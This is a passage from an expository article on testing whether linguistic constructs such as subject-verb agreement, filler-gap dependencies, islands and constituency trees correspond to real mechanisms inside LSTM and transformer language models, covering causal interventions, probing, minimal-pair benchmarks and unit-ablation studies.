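# Linguistic theory as a source of candidate mechanisms for syntax in language models

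## Grammatical constructs as hypotheses about how a network works

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Training starts from random weights, the numbers that determine how the network transforms its input, and gradually adjusts them to make the word that actually follows in the training text more probable. Linguists have spent decades working out what separates a sentence from a string of words that merely resembles one, and they describe the difference with constructs such as subject, gap and syntactic tree. The network's designers build in neither these constructs nor any other grammar. Linzen and Baroni (2020) note in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* that such a network works on sequences of real numbers with no transparent relation to the structures of linguistics.

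Models trained this way nevertheless produce grammatical English, so something inside them may play the role that linguists assign to subjects and trees. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, have developed a way to test this. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, recommend taking a candidate account of a network's behaviour from linguistics or cognitive science and testing it on the network's internals. Linguistic theory supplies hypotheses for these tests. Some may be right about the model, and others may fit only because the analyst's method was too flexible. Telling these apart requires a clear idea of what each construct is, what a network computes, and what would count as a match between the two.

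### The constructs

In English subject-verb agreement, a present-tense verb changes form with the number of its subject, as in "the key *is* on the table" and "the keys *are* on the table." The verb agrees with the subject's head, or main noun, even when other words separate the two. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," the noun right before "are" is "cabinet", which is singular but doesn't determine the verb's form. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, use the term attractor for a noun like this, which stands between the subject's head and the verb and differs from the head in number. Two sentences that differ only in the property under test, such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is", form a minimal pair. Grammar puts no limit on the distance between the head and the verb, so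 no list of short word sequences can cover the rule. In one of Linzen and colleagues' examples, which begins "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is", ten words separate them.

A filler-gap dependency links a displaced phrase, the filler, to the place where the listener interprets it, the gap. In "I know what she smiled at", the filler is "what" and the gap is the empty position after "at". A filler and a gap require each other, so "I know what she smiled at it", which has no gap, and "I know that she smiled at", which has no filler, are both ungrammatical. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions contain these dependencies, some without any question word. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald give the example "The bagel, I liked" in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025). They also note that a filler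 can sit in a higher clause than its gap, as in "I know what he said she smiled at", whereas a verb and the subject it agrees with always belong to the same clause.

In 1967, the linguist John Ross described parts of a sentence that a filler such as "what" cannot be moved out of, and called them islands. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, even though its meaning can be worked out, because the gap is in only one of two verb phrases joined by "and". *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists complex noun phrases, wh-clauses and adjunct clauses among the other islands. "I know what she left because he broke" violates the adjunct constraint. Linguists care about islands partly because children respond to some of these constraints as early as age three without being taught them.

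The prohibition also varies in strength. "I know what she looked down and saw" has the same coordinated shape as the sentence about art, but people typically accept it. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) uses ratings from 442 people, who judged 46 such coordinated verb phrases on a scale from 1 to 7. Acceptability varied gradually with the words chosen. The hypothesis that a network contains an on-off switch for islands would therefore not fit the human data.

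Linguists usually state all these rules in terms of a syntactic tree, either a dependency tree or a constituency tree. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In the cabinet sentence, an edge labelled "subject" links "are" directly to "keys", while "cabinet" depends on "keys" through "to" and has no direct link to the verb. A constituency tree groups words into phrases inside larger phrases: [the keys [to [the cabinet]]] [are [on [the table]]]. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) measure this nesting in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* by counting the tree nodes still open at each word. In their sentence "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are" because the subject phrase has ended.

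### What an LSTM and a transformer compute

The older of the two network designs that matter for this research is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps its whole record of the sentence so far in a fixed set of numbers, which it updates at every word. Each unit has a memory cell and three gates, and a gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each word. In words, the update is:

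- new cell value = forget gate × old cell value + input gate × candidate value
- output = output gate × tanh(new cell value)

The candidate is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the current word and the network's previous state, and tanh maps the cell value into the same range. Suppose a unit's candidate is 0.9 at a plural noun and −0.9 at a singular one, and the unit writes 0.9 into its cell at "keys". If the forget gate then stays at 1 and the input gate at 0 through "to the cabinet", the cell still holds 0.9 when the verb is due. If the forget gate drops to 0 and the input gate rises to 1 at "cabinet", the cell holds −0.9 and the subject's number is lost. The equations allow both outcomes, so how the gates behave depends on training. The loss is final, at least in that unit, because, as Linzen and Baroni explain, a standard LSTM has no access to its earlier states.

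The transformer, the design behind current large language models, keeps a long vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it.

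Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds a transformed version to the stream. Separate parts of the head's parameters determine which positions it reads from and what it copies from them. The MLP works within a single position. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The result is called the neuron's activation, a term researchers also use for any number that a network computes while processing an input. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

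*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers at every position. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model like this has to produce "are" from the residual stream at "cabinet". The information that the subject is plural comes from "keys", three tokens earlier, so at least one attention head must help move it to "cabinet".

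### Why a grammar is not yet a mechanism

A grammar classifies sentences. A sentence either satisfies or violates the rule that a verb agrees with the head of its subject, but the rule doesn't specify the order of operations, where to store the subject's number or when to look it up. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a mathematical definition of a function captures which outputs go with which inputs. A computational model must also have variables that cause one another to take their values, so that we can work out what would happen if one of them were different. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) place interpretability at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between the raw weights and the input-output behavior.

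To get from the agreement rule to that level, one has to add processing steps. Yao and colleagues list the minimum for a model that must predict the verb:

1. Recognise the subject and store its number ("plural", at "keys").
2. Carry that number to the position where the prediction happens ("cabinet").
3. License the matching verb form (raise the probability of "are" over that of "is").

They went on to find a small circuit in pythia-1b that fits this outline. But the outline's use of "recognise" leaves most of the syntax unexplained. The network has to select "keys" rather than "cabinet", and the outline doesn't specify where that happens. A single LSTM unit that stores the subject's number needs its input gate shut at "cabinet", so some signal that a prepositional phrase is in progress must reach the gate by then. A transformer could mark every noun for number and leave the selection to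 the attention head that reads from the prediction position. Both procedures satisfy the same rule of grammar, and one model may use several. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports two routes in long-distance sentences, one directly from the subject to the final token and one in two hops. It also reports a third route, for verbs inside relative clauses, that needs no attention.

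Other procedures break the rule but usually produce the right verb form. The simplest is to agree with the nearest noun, meaning the last noun before the verb. Linzen and colleagues trained a network that saw only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it got around 95% of agreement cases in Wikipedia text right, since sentences are often short and the verb often directly follows its subject. The nearest-noun rule is always wrong when the last intervening noun is an attractor. Another shortcut is to agree with the first noun of the sentence, which Linzen and Baroni report as a known weakness of LSTMs. The sentence beginnings below show where the three rules give different verb forms.

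| Beginning | Subject's head | Nearest noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys … | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinets … | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet … | are | **is** | are |
| The toys that the boy … | is | is | **are** |
| In the drawers the key to the cabinets … | is | **are** | **are** |

The cabinet sentence can reveal that a model makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, but a model that uses the first noun will get it right. A test set made up only of such sentences therefore can't distinguish the first-noun shortcut from syntax. Lakretz and colleagues found that an LSTM that handles agreement well has some units that encode the number of the last noun and others that retain the subject's number.

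### Causal abstraction and the swap test

Causal abstraction defines precisely when a simple procedure is a true description of a complicated network. The procedure, called the high-level model, has a few variables with clear meanings, such as "number of the subject". The analyst matches each variable to a place in the network, which might be a group of neurons or the residual stream at one position after one layer. The description is correct if changing a variable in the high-level model always leads to the same output as making the corresponding change in the network.

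Researchers test this with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations at the chosen place. They then run it on a second input, the base, replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this kind of test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum at a place L, and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher then runs it on (4, 5, 6) and copies the activations at L into the run on (1, 2, 3). If L holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But a network that stored y + z at L would also output 12, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, so this swap cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. Copying the activations from a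 run on (4, 6, 9) can, because the output should be 13 if L holds x + y and 16 if it holds y + z. The formal definition therefore requires the network's output to match the hypothesis's prediction for every pair of inputs.

The same swap works for agreement. The base is "The key to the cabinet", after which the model prefers "is", and the source is "The keys to the cabinet". The hypothesis is that the residual stream at "cabinet", after one of the middle layers, holds the number of the subject. If it does, pasting in the source's activations there should set the variable to plural, and the model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with the ungrammatical "are". If this position holds the number of the nearest noun instead, the model should still prefer "is", because "cabinet" is singular in both sentences. With "The key to the cabinets" as the source, the model should still prefer "is"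 if the position holds the subject's number, and switch to "are" if it holds the nearest noun's number.

Swapping the stream at "key" before the first layer amounts to replacing the word, and swapping the stream at "cabinet" after the last layer replaces the finished prediction, so both swaps succeed whatever procedure the model uses. Swaps at the layers in between are more informative. The layer at which a swap at "cabinet" begins to work shows roughly when information about grammatical number reaches that word.

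A swap can also succeed partially. Yao and colleagues measure an agreement gap, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms. Suppose the gap is +3 on the base, which makes "is" about 20 times as probable as "are", and −3 on the source, and the swap brings the base to −2. The gap has then moved 5 of the 6 units between the two sentences, a sufficiency of 83%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) instead measures the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model agree, and calls the abstraction exact only at 100% and approximate below that. Ablation is a blunter edit that replaces an activation with zero or with its average. It can show that the model needs a component for agreement, but not what information the component carried.

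Copying a whole residual stream vector from one run into another transfers everything in it that differs between the two runs, but a variable may occupy only one direction in that vector, spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns which direction to swap.

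For filler-gap dependencies, the natural variable is whether there is a filler whose gap has not yet appeared. Linguists group questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the gazelle that the lion ate") together, so a bolder hypothesis is that the model uses one such variable for all three. An island would be something that blocks this variable, more or less strongly depending on the words. A tree is harder to handle because it relates all the words of a sentence at once, and no single value captures it. A researcher therefore has to decide which part of the tree to swap and how the model's behavior should then change.

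### Four steps of evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain that interpretability papers often report correlations in causal language. They sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from associations through interventions to counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Claims about grammatical constructs can be sorted in a similar way, on a scale of four steps.

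1. The construct is decodable. A probe, a small model trained to predict a linguistic label from a network's activations, recovers "plural" from the stream at "cabinet". The information is therefore present, though it may be idle. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a small example network to make this point: a probe reads a quantity off its activations successfully, although the network's output never depends on it.

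2. Changing the construct changes behaviour. The swap turns "is" into "are". For Joshi and colleagues a result of this kind holds under the conditions tested, and it does not yet show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism.

3. The effect holds for new words and structures. A place found with "key" and "keys" should also work when the source is "The boxes near the door", when a relative clause separates subject and verb, and when the choice is between "has" and "have". If the swap works only for "keys", it has revealed a fact about one noun.

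4. Rival explanations are excluded. These include shortcuts such as the nearest-noun rule, and also the possibility that the method itself created the effect. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, run two checks of this sort on swaps that they learned from agreement sentences. The swap should not affect the choice between "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car", and it should have no grip on filler-gap sentences.

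A construct that passes only the first step is decodable. A construct is causally real when an internal variable matches it and changing that variable changes behaviour as the construct predicts, including on new sentences. It is imposed by the analysis when it appears to be present because of the probe, the search method or the test sentences. In an extreme form of this last problem, which philosophers discussed long before language models, almost any object can count as running almost any program if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that loose mappings likewise yield too many claims about what a system represents.

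The fourth step is open-ended because it depends on which rival hypotheses people have thought of. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for the hypotheses that the available evidence cannot separate. For example, "number of the subject" and "number of the first noun" stay in the same class after any number of successful swaps between "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", because the subject is the first noun in both. Separating them requires a sentence such as one that begins "In the drawers the key to the cabinets", where the first noun is plural but the subject is singular.

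## What grammatical judgements from model outputs can show

A language model assigns probabilities to sentences rather than labelling them grammatical or ungrammatical. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that probability was no guide to grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and its reversal is not, but neither string had ever occurred in English, so he expected any statistical model to rule out both alike. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, measured the surprisal of both strings in an LSTM. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability, so each extra bit halves the probability. The grammatical string came to 78 bits and the reversed one to 100. However, the famous sentence may have been in the training data, and a nonsense sentence of their own was only one bit less surprising than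 a scrambled version. The same LSTM also gave the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" 59 bits and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" 70, because the grammatical sentence has rarer words.

Minimal pairs remove most of this interference, since the two members share nearly all their words. The model passes if it gives the grammatical member a higher probability. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, "are" should be more probable than "is". BLiMP, a benchmark that Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, contains 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs covering 12 phenomena, including agreement and islands. A model scores a point whenever it gives the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The method needs no extra training and works on any model whose probabilities are available. But accuracy doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers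 the right answer. As Wilcox, Futrell and Levy point out, a model that gives the right continuation a probability of 0.5001 and the wrong one 0.4999 passes just as a confident model does.

### Agreement without help from meaning

Linzen and colleagues applied this comparison to LSTMs in 2016, using about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia. They trained one small network directly to predict whether the upcoming verb was singular or plural, and another only to predict the next word. The directly trained network made errors on 0.83% of the test sentences. Its error rate rose to about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and to 17.6% with four attractors. The language model's overall error rate was 6.78%, higher than that of the networks that were given only the nouns. It did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, which means that the attractors were biasing it towards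 the wrong form. A language model from Google with more than 300 times as many units still made errors on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to learn agreement.

Sixteen months later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), including Linzen, reversed that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained an LSTM only to predict words, using 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, and tried many training settings to find good ones. On the 2016 attractor sentences, it far outperformed Google's model and came close to the network with direct training. The earlier failure was specific to particular models and did not show a limit on what word prediction can teach.

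They also addressed a shortcut that the 2016 test had allowed. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. So they replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The test items covered four languages, and in each item at least three words separated the two agreeing words. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The last two columns are for weaker models, an LSTM limited to five-word windows and a model built on counts of five-word sequences.

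| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word LSTM, nonsense | Five-word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original Italian sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only two or three points above the LSTM. Meaning therefore explains little of the LSTM's success. In Russian, the LSTM limited to a five-word window nearly matches the full one, although the first of the two agreeing words often falls outside that window. Other nearby words can indicate the right form, as in some of the Italian items, where an adjective close to the target already has the right number. The gain from longer memory is clearest in English, but the English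 test has only 41 original sentences and two constructions. The test also leaves out the model's other predictions. On nonsense sentences, neither form of the target word was ever the model's most probable continuation, so the score compares two words to which the model gave low probability.

### Fillers, gaps and islands

Testing a filler-gap dependency takes more than the one comparison needed for agreement, because the filler and the gap each require the other. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, therefore built each test item from four sentences, with or without a filler and with or without a gap. They added up the surprisal from the place where the gap is, or would be, to the end of the clause. The surprisals below are invented for illustration.

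| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise: 20 bits | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise: 17 bits |
| Filler | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise: 21 bits | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise: 14 bits |

The measure, which they call the wh-licensing interaction, subtracts one effect of the filler from the other:

- interaction = [S(filler, no gap) − S(no filler, no gap)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)]
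- here: (21 − 20) − (14 − 17) = 1 + 3 = 4 bits

In this example, "what" makes the extra "a gazelle" slightly less expected, and it makes the missing object 3 bits less surprising, or eight times as probable. Sentence length doesn't affect the result because each subtraction compares identical words. Any general effect of the filler cancels out too. If "what" made every continuation 2 bits more surprising, the calculation would be (23 − 20) − (16 − 17), which is still 4. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) gives about 4 bits as typical for real models on simple sentences like these.

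Wilcox and colleagues tested two LSTMs, Google's and Gulordava's. Both showed a clearly positive interaction between filler and gap for gaps in subject, object and prepositional positions, and 8 to 12 extra words between the two hardly weakened it. For a model based on five-word counts, the interaction was exactly zero, since the filler lies outside its window.

If a model has learned an island constraint, the interaction between filler and gap should shrink when the gap is inside an island. In the 2018 tests, it shrank for most wh-islands, adjunct islands and complex noun phrases. But neither Google's LSTM nor Gulordava's learned that subjects are islands. English allows "I know who the family bought the painting by" but not "I know who the painting by fetched a high price". Google's model treated both sentences as acceptable, and Gulordava's treated both as island violations.

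A shrinking interaction could also mean that complicated clauses make a network lose track of whatever came before them. Two controls provide evidence against this. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) placed a legitimate gap after the island. In Google's LSTM, a missing filler raised surprisal by only about one bit at a gap inside the island, but by two to five bits at the later gap, so the network had kept track of the filler while largely ignoring it inside the island. A transformer in the same study did not show this recovery for complex noun phrases. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) used gender as a control. In "The actress got mad after they insulted his performance", the pronoun is inside an adjunct clause, and a model that had forgotten the actress should assign "his" no higher surprisal than "her". Island clauses weakened the link between filler and gap but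 left the gender expectation intact.

The 2021 study tested seven types of island on four neural models, the two LSTMs and the transformers GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 24 of the 28 tests, the filler's effect was significantly weaker inside the island. The weakest results were for left branches ("how expensive you bought a car") and for islands inside subjects. Coordination gave the largest effects, although people's ratings of coordinated sentences vary with the words chosen. A significant reduction is a lenient criterion, because a model can meet it while still expecting a gap inside an island, only somewhat less than elsewhere.

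### Teaching one construction and testing another

If a network used one shared variable for questions, clefts and topicalization ("These snacks, Mary bought"), training it on more examples of one should improve its performance on all of them. In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this on Gulordava's LSTM. They retrained it on its original Wikipedia text, around three million sentences, plus 864 grammatical sentences such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought today" and "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today". Then they measured the effect of fillers in embedded questions, clefts, topicalization and tough-movement ("These snacks are tough to buy").

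Both before and after the extra training, the LSTM handled the basic dependency in every construction except topicalization, which did not improve. After the training, it was more sensitive to islands in clefts and embedded questions but less sensitive to them in tough-movement. Howitt and colleagues conclude that it learns each construction separately, from surface patterns.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. A second experiment added 864 topicalized sentences instead, and the network still learned only half of the dependency in topicalization itself. It learned that a filler makes a gap less surprising, but not that a filler makes a filled object surprising. If so few sentences couldn't teach the construction they came from, the lack of transfer to another construction could reflect either too few examples or separate representations. The more notable result is that, before these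 additions, the network already handled questions and clefts but had learned nothing from them about topicalization.

Howitt and colleagues also found that the interaction measure can hide a failure in one of its two halves. In clefts, the original LSTM's interaction shrank inside islands, as it should. But when they examined the halves separately, only the half for gaps behaved correctly. In the other half, the grammatical sentence with a filled object was more surprising than the ungrammatical one.

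### Trees from deleted words

The tests so far look at one dependency at a time, not at a whole tree. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, looked for evidence of whole trees by giving people and chatbots a puzzle they had never seen. They told participants that John would say "she had" in place of "She had an idea", and asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". The example fits several rules, such as dropping the last two words or dropping the object. The answer "We put together" deletes a constituent, a group of words that forms a unit in the tree, while "We put some" deletes words that don't form one.

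People and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) both deleted constituents far more often than chance. On English sentences matched word for word with Chinese ones, people deleted constituents 93% of the time and ChatGPT 87%. In Chinese, the rates were 97% and 43%. The type of constituent also depended on the language. When a sentence ended in a phrase like "for the future", people and ChatGPT tended to delete the whole phrase in English but only the noun phrase in Chinese. An LSTM trained from scratch on the task needed about 50 examples before it deleted constituents as often as people and ChatGPT did.

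Liu and colleagues then presented the same sentence with many different examples and collected the deletions. In their illustration, participants delete "the cat" from "John found the cat" in 530 of 1,000 trials, "found the cat" in 440 and "John found" in 30. The tree [John [found [the cat]]] contains the first two strings as units and so accounts for 97% of the deletions, while [[John found] [the cat]] accounts for 56%. An algorithm searches for the tree that accounts for the most deletions. For real sentences, the best trees accounted for about 80% of the deletions, both for people and for ChatGPT, and they overlapped with linguists' trees more than chance allows. Because the search considers only trees, it would return one for any set of answers, so the evidence comes from the 80% and the overlap.

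The version of the study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2025 had 372 participants. In the *Peer Review File* for that version, one reviewer worried that ChatGPT had seen annotated trees in training. Liu and colleagues responded by testing meaningless sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". ChatGPT still favoured constituents, though it often refused to answer. In another new analysis, both people and ChatGPT were more likely to keep the preposition when it formed a familiar pair with the verb, as in "look at". A second reviewer concluded from these two analyses that word-specific cues were intertwined with whatever syntax was involved. A reader's comment under Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) goes further, suggesting that a model could delete whichever words cohere best as a chunk, which are usually constituents. That would explain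 a preference for single constituents without any nested tree. The language-specific rules are harder to explain this way, because "for the future" and "the future" are both good chunks.

### The dispute over learnability

Researchers have also used output tests to examine an old argument about how children learn language, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. It holds that the sentences children hear are compatible with countless grammars, yet children settle on the right one, which no general-purpose learner would do. The conclusion is that children must start with biases specific to language. Islands are often used as an example.

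Wilcox, Futrell and Levy use their results to challenge the premise about general-purpose learners. Their networks start from random weights and could learn from many kinds of data besides language, yet they acquire most island effects from text alone. Gulordava's LSTM was trained on about as many words as a child hears in eight years, at an estimated 30,000 words a day, and GPT-3 on about as many as a hundred people hear in their lifetimes. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy regard the argument as refuted for these structures. Steven Piantadosi goes much further in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), where he treats the success of large models as undermining the case for innate grammar in general. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald take a milder position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They see the models as proof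 that gradient, usage-based learning of language is possible, but hold that linguistic theory remains necessary.

In *Large language models and the argument from the poverty of the stimulus* (2024), Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir reply to Wilcox, Futrell and Levy with a study of sentences in which one gap makes another acceptable. "I know what she filed the letter without reading" is unacceptable because its gap is inside an adjunct island. "I know what she filed without reading" is acceptable because it also has a gap after "filed". Linguists call the gap after "reading" parasitic. According to Howitt and colleagues' summary, existing models did poorly on parasitic gaps and on coordinated sentences with a gap in each half, but adding examples of both to the training text brought a model into line with human judgements. The network could therefore represent the pattern but had not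 learned it from ordinary text. Lan, Chemla and Katzir read this as support for the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that the input is too poor and children need something more.

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy had already conceded that a model's failure doesn't prove a structure is unlearnable, since another general-purpose learner might manage with the same text. This favours their side, because one successful learner is enough to refute the premise of unlearnability, while no number of failures can establish it. But the learner has to succeed completely, and with about as much text as a child has had at the same stage. Children respond to some island constraints at three, after about 33 million words by the same estimate, roughly a third of what the LSTM read. And a network that passes the island tests but fails on parasitic gaps has acquired some generalization that matches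 English on the sentences in the first study but not on those in the second. Even a full success would not explain why islands are similar across unrelated languages, and Wilcox, Futrell and Levy expect the stronger arguments about innateness to come from that similarity.

### Many mechanisms behind one output

Even on the sentences tested, correct judgements can hide a shortcut, because a model's preference for one verb form can be the sum of several influences. Suppose that the subject's head adds 2 to the log-odds of the verb form that agrees with it, and the nearest noun adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the form that agrees with that noun. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model favours the plural verb by 0.5. It would pass every test with one attractor, even though the nearest noun influences each choice. After "The keys to the cabinets", the margin rises to 3.5. Margins can thus reveal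 an influence that accuracy conceals, but they don't show which parts of the network produce it.

The same holds for the other constructs. A model can produce the same surprisals whether it has a single variable for "filler waiting for a gap" or a separate variable for each construction. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their deletions favour constituency trees over dependency trees, because a constituent generally corresponds to a cluster of linked words in a dependency tree.

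Two networks can assign the same probabilities to every sentence and still compute agreement differently. In "The keys to the cabinet are", one network might pass the subject's number along from word to word until the verb, while another might retrieve it directly from "keys" when the verb is due. No minimal pair can distinguish these networks, but an intervention can. Replacing the activations at "to" with those from a sentence about a single key will change the verb only in the network that passes the number along.

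## Number and syntax units in LSTM language models

Gulordava and colleagues released their trained LSTM, and other groups soon began to study its internals. The network has two layers of 650 units each, and it must store the subject's number somewhere in those 1,300 units between "keys" and "are". Researchers looked for where it was stored, first with probes and then by switching off one unit at a time.

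### Following number through a sentence

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to predict from an LSTM's internal state whether the main verb would be singular or plural. They used 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and trained separate probes for the cell values, the outputs and each of the three gates in both layers. The probe on the second layer's cell values did best. Averaged over all words, it was right 91% of the time in sentences where the LSTM chose the correct verb form, and 65% of the time where it chose the wrong one.

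They then trained a new probe for each word position and tested it at all the other positions to see whether the network stored number in the same form throughout. Probes trained at the subject and at the verb both worked poorly four words after the subject, while probes trained on the words in between transferred well to one another. The LSTM apparently represents number in one way when it has just processed a noun or verb and in another way between the subject and the verb.

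In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes did worse from the subject onwards, before any attractor had appeared, and fell below chance after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore tried to correct the number information at the subject. They paused the LSTM there and used a probe to predict the verb's number. They then moved the cell values and outputs a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error, and ran the LSTM on the rest of the sentence. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the correction, "suggests" was more probable, mainly because the probability of "suggest" fell. The probabilities of the other words barely changed.

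With the correction, accuracy on Gulordava's English test sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the originals and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions. Giulianelli and colleagues call this a very large effect, but it amounts to 3 more correct choices out of 41 originals and 18 more out of 369 nonsense sentences. The correction also needed the right answer as an input. Still, the experiment shows that the probes had found something the LSTM uses, because shifting its state slightly at the subject, in the direction the probes identified, changed its choice of verb several words later.

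### Switching off one unit at a time

A probe that reads 650 values at once doesn't show which of them store the number. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues searched the same network unit by unit. They wrote seven sentence templates, filled them with random words, and generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They fixed one unit's activation at zero, measured how often the LSTM still gave the correct verb form the higher probability, and repeated this for all 1,300 units.

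Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when the subject was singular. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than ten points.

| Sentence (singular version) | Second noun | Singular subject, intact | Without 988 | Plural subject, intact | Without 776 |
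|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | none | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| the boy probably greets | none | 100 | – | 99.6 | – |
| the boy most probably greets | none | 99.9 | – | 99.3 | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | none | 98.7 | 82 | 99.3 | 79.2 |
| the boy near Pat greets | singular name | 99.3 | – | 68.9 | 39.9 |
| the boy near the car greets | same number as subject | 99.2 | – | 99.0 | 78.3 |
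| the boy near the car greets | attractor | 87.2 | 54.2 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| the boy near the car kindly greets | same number as subject | 99.5 | – | 99.8 | – |
| the boy near the car kindly greets | attractor | 91.2 | 54.0 | 99.2 | 63.7 |

Without unit 776, the LSTM does no better than chance at choosing between a singular and a plural verb after "The boys near the car". On the Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues' 2016 study, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 lowered it by less than ten points.

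Performance on the short sentences held up after both removals, so number must also be stored elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units and tracked its predictions across sentences with an attractor. It was accurate for a few words and then reliably wrong at the attractor, because those units had switched to the number of the new noun. Ten units in the second layer behave this way and have connections that favour one verb form over the other. Removing these ten hurt performance on the short sentences more than removing random sets of ten units.

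The network therefore contains the nearest-noun rule, spread over at least ten short-range units, alongside two long-range units that store the subject's number, and the verb form depends on both. The long-range units almost always held the right number even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units outweighed them, but did not test this. The result is hard to reconcile with Giulianelli's finding that errors begin with a poor encoding of the subject's number. The difference may come from the sentences, which were natural in Giulianelli's study and built from templates in Lakretz's, or from Giulianelli's probes, which mixed both kinds of unit.

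### How a unit holds a number

The LSTM update given earlier in words looks like this in symbols, for a single unit at word t:

- C(t) = f(t) × C(t−1) + i(t) × C̃(t)
- h(t) = o(t) × tanh(C(t))

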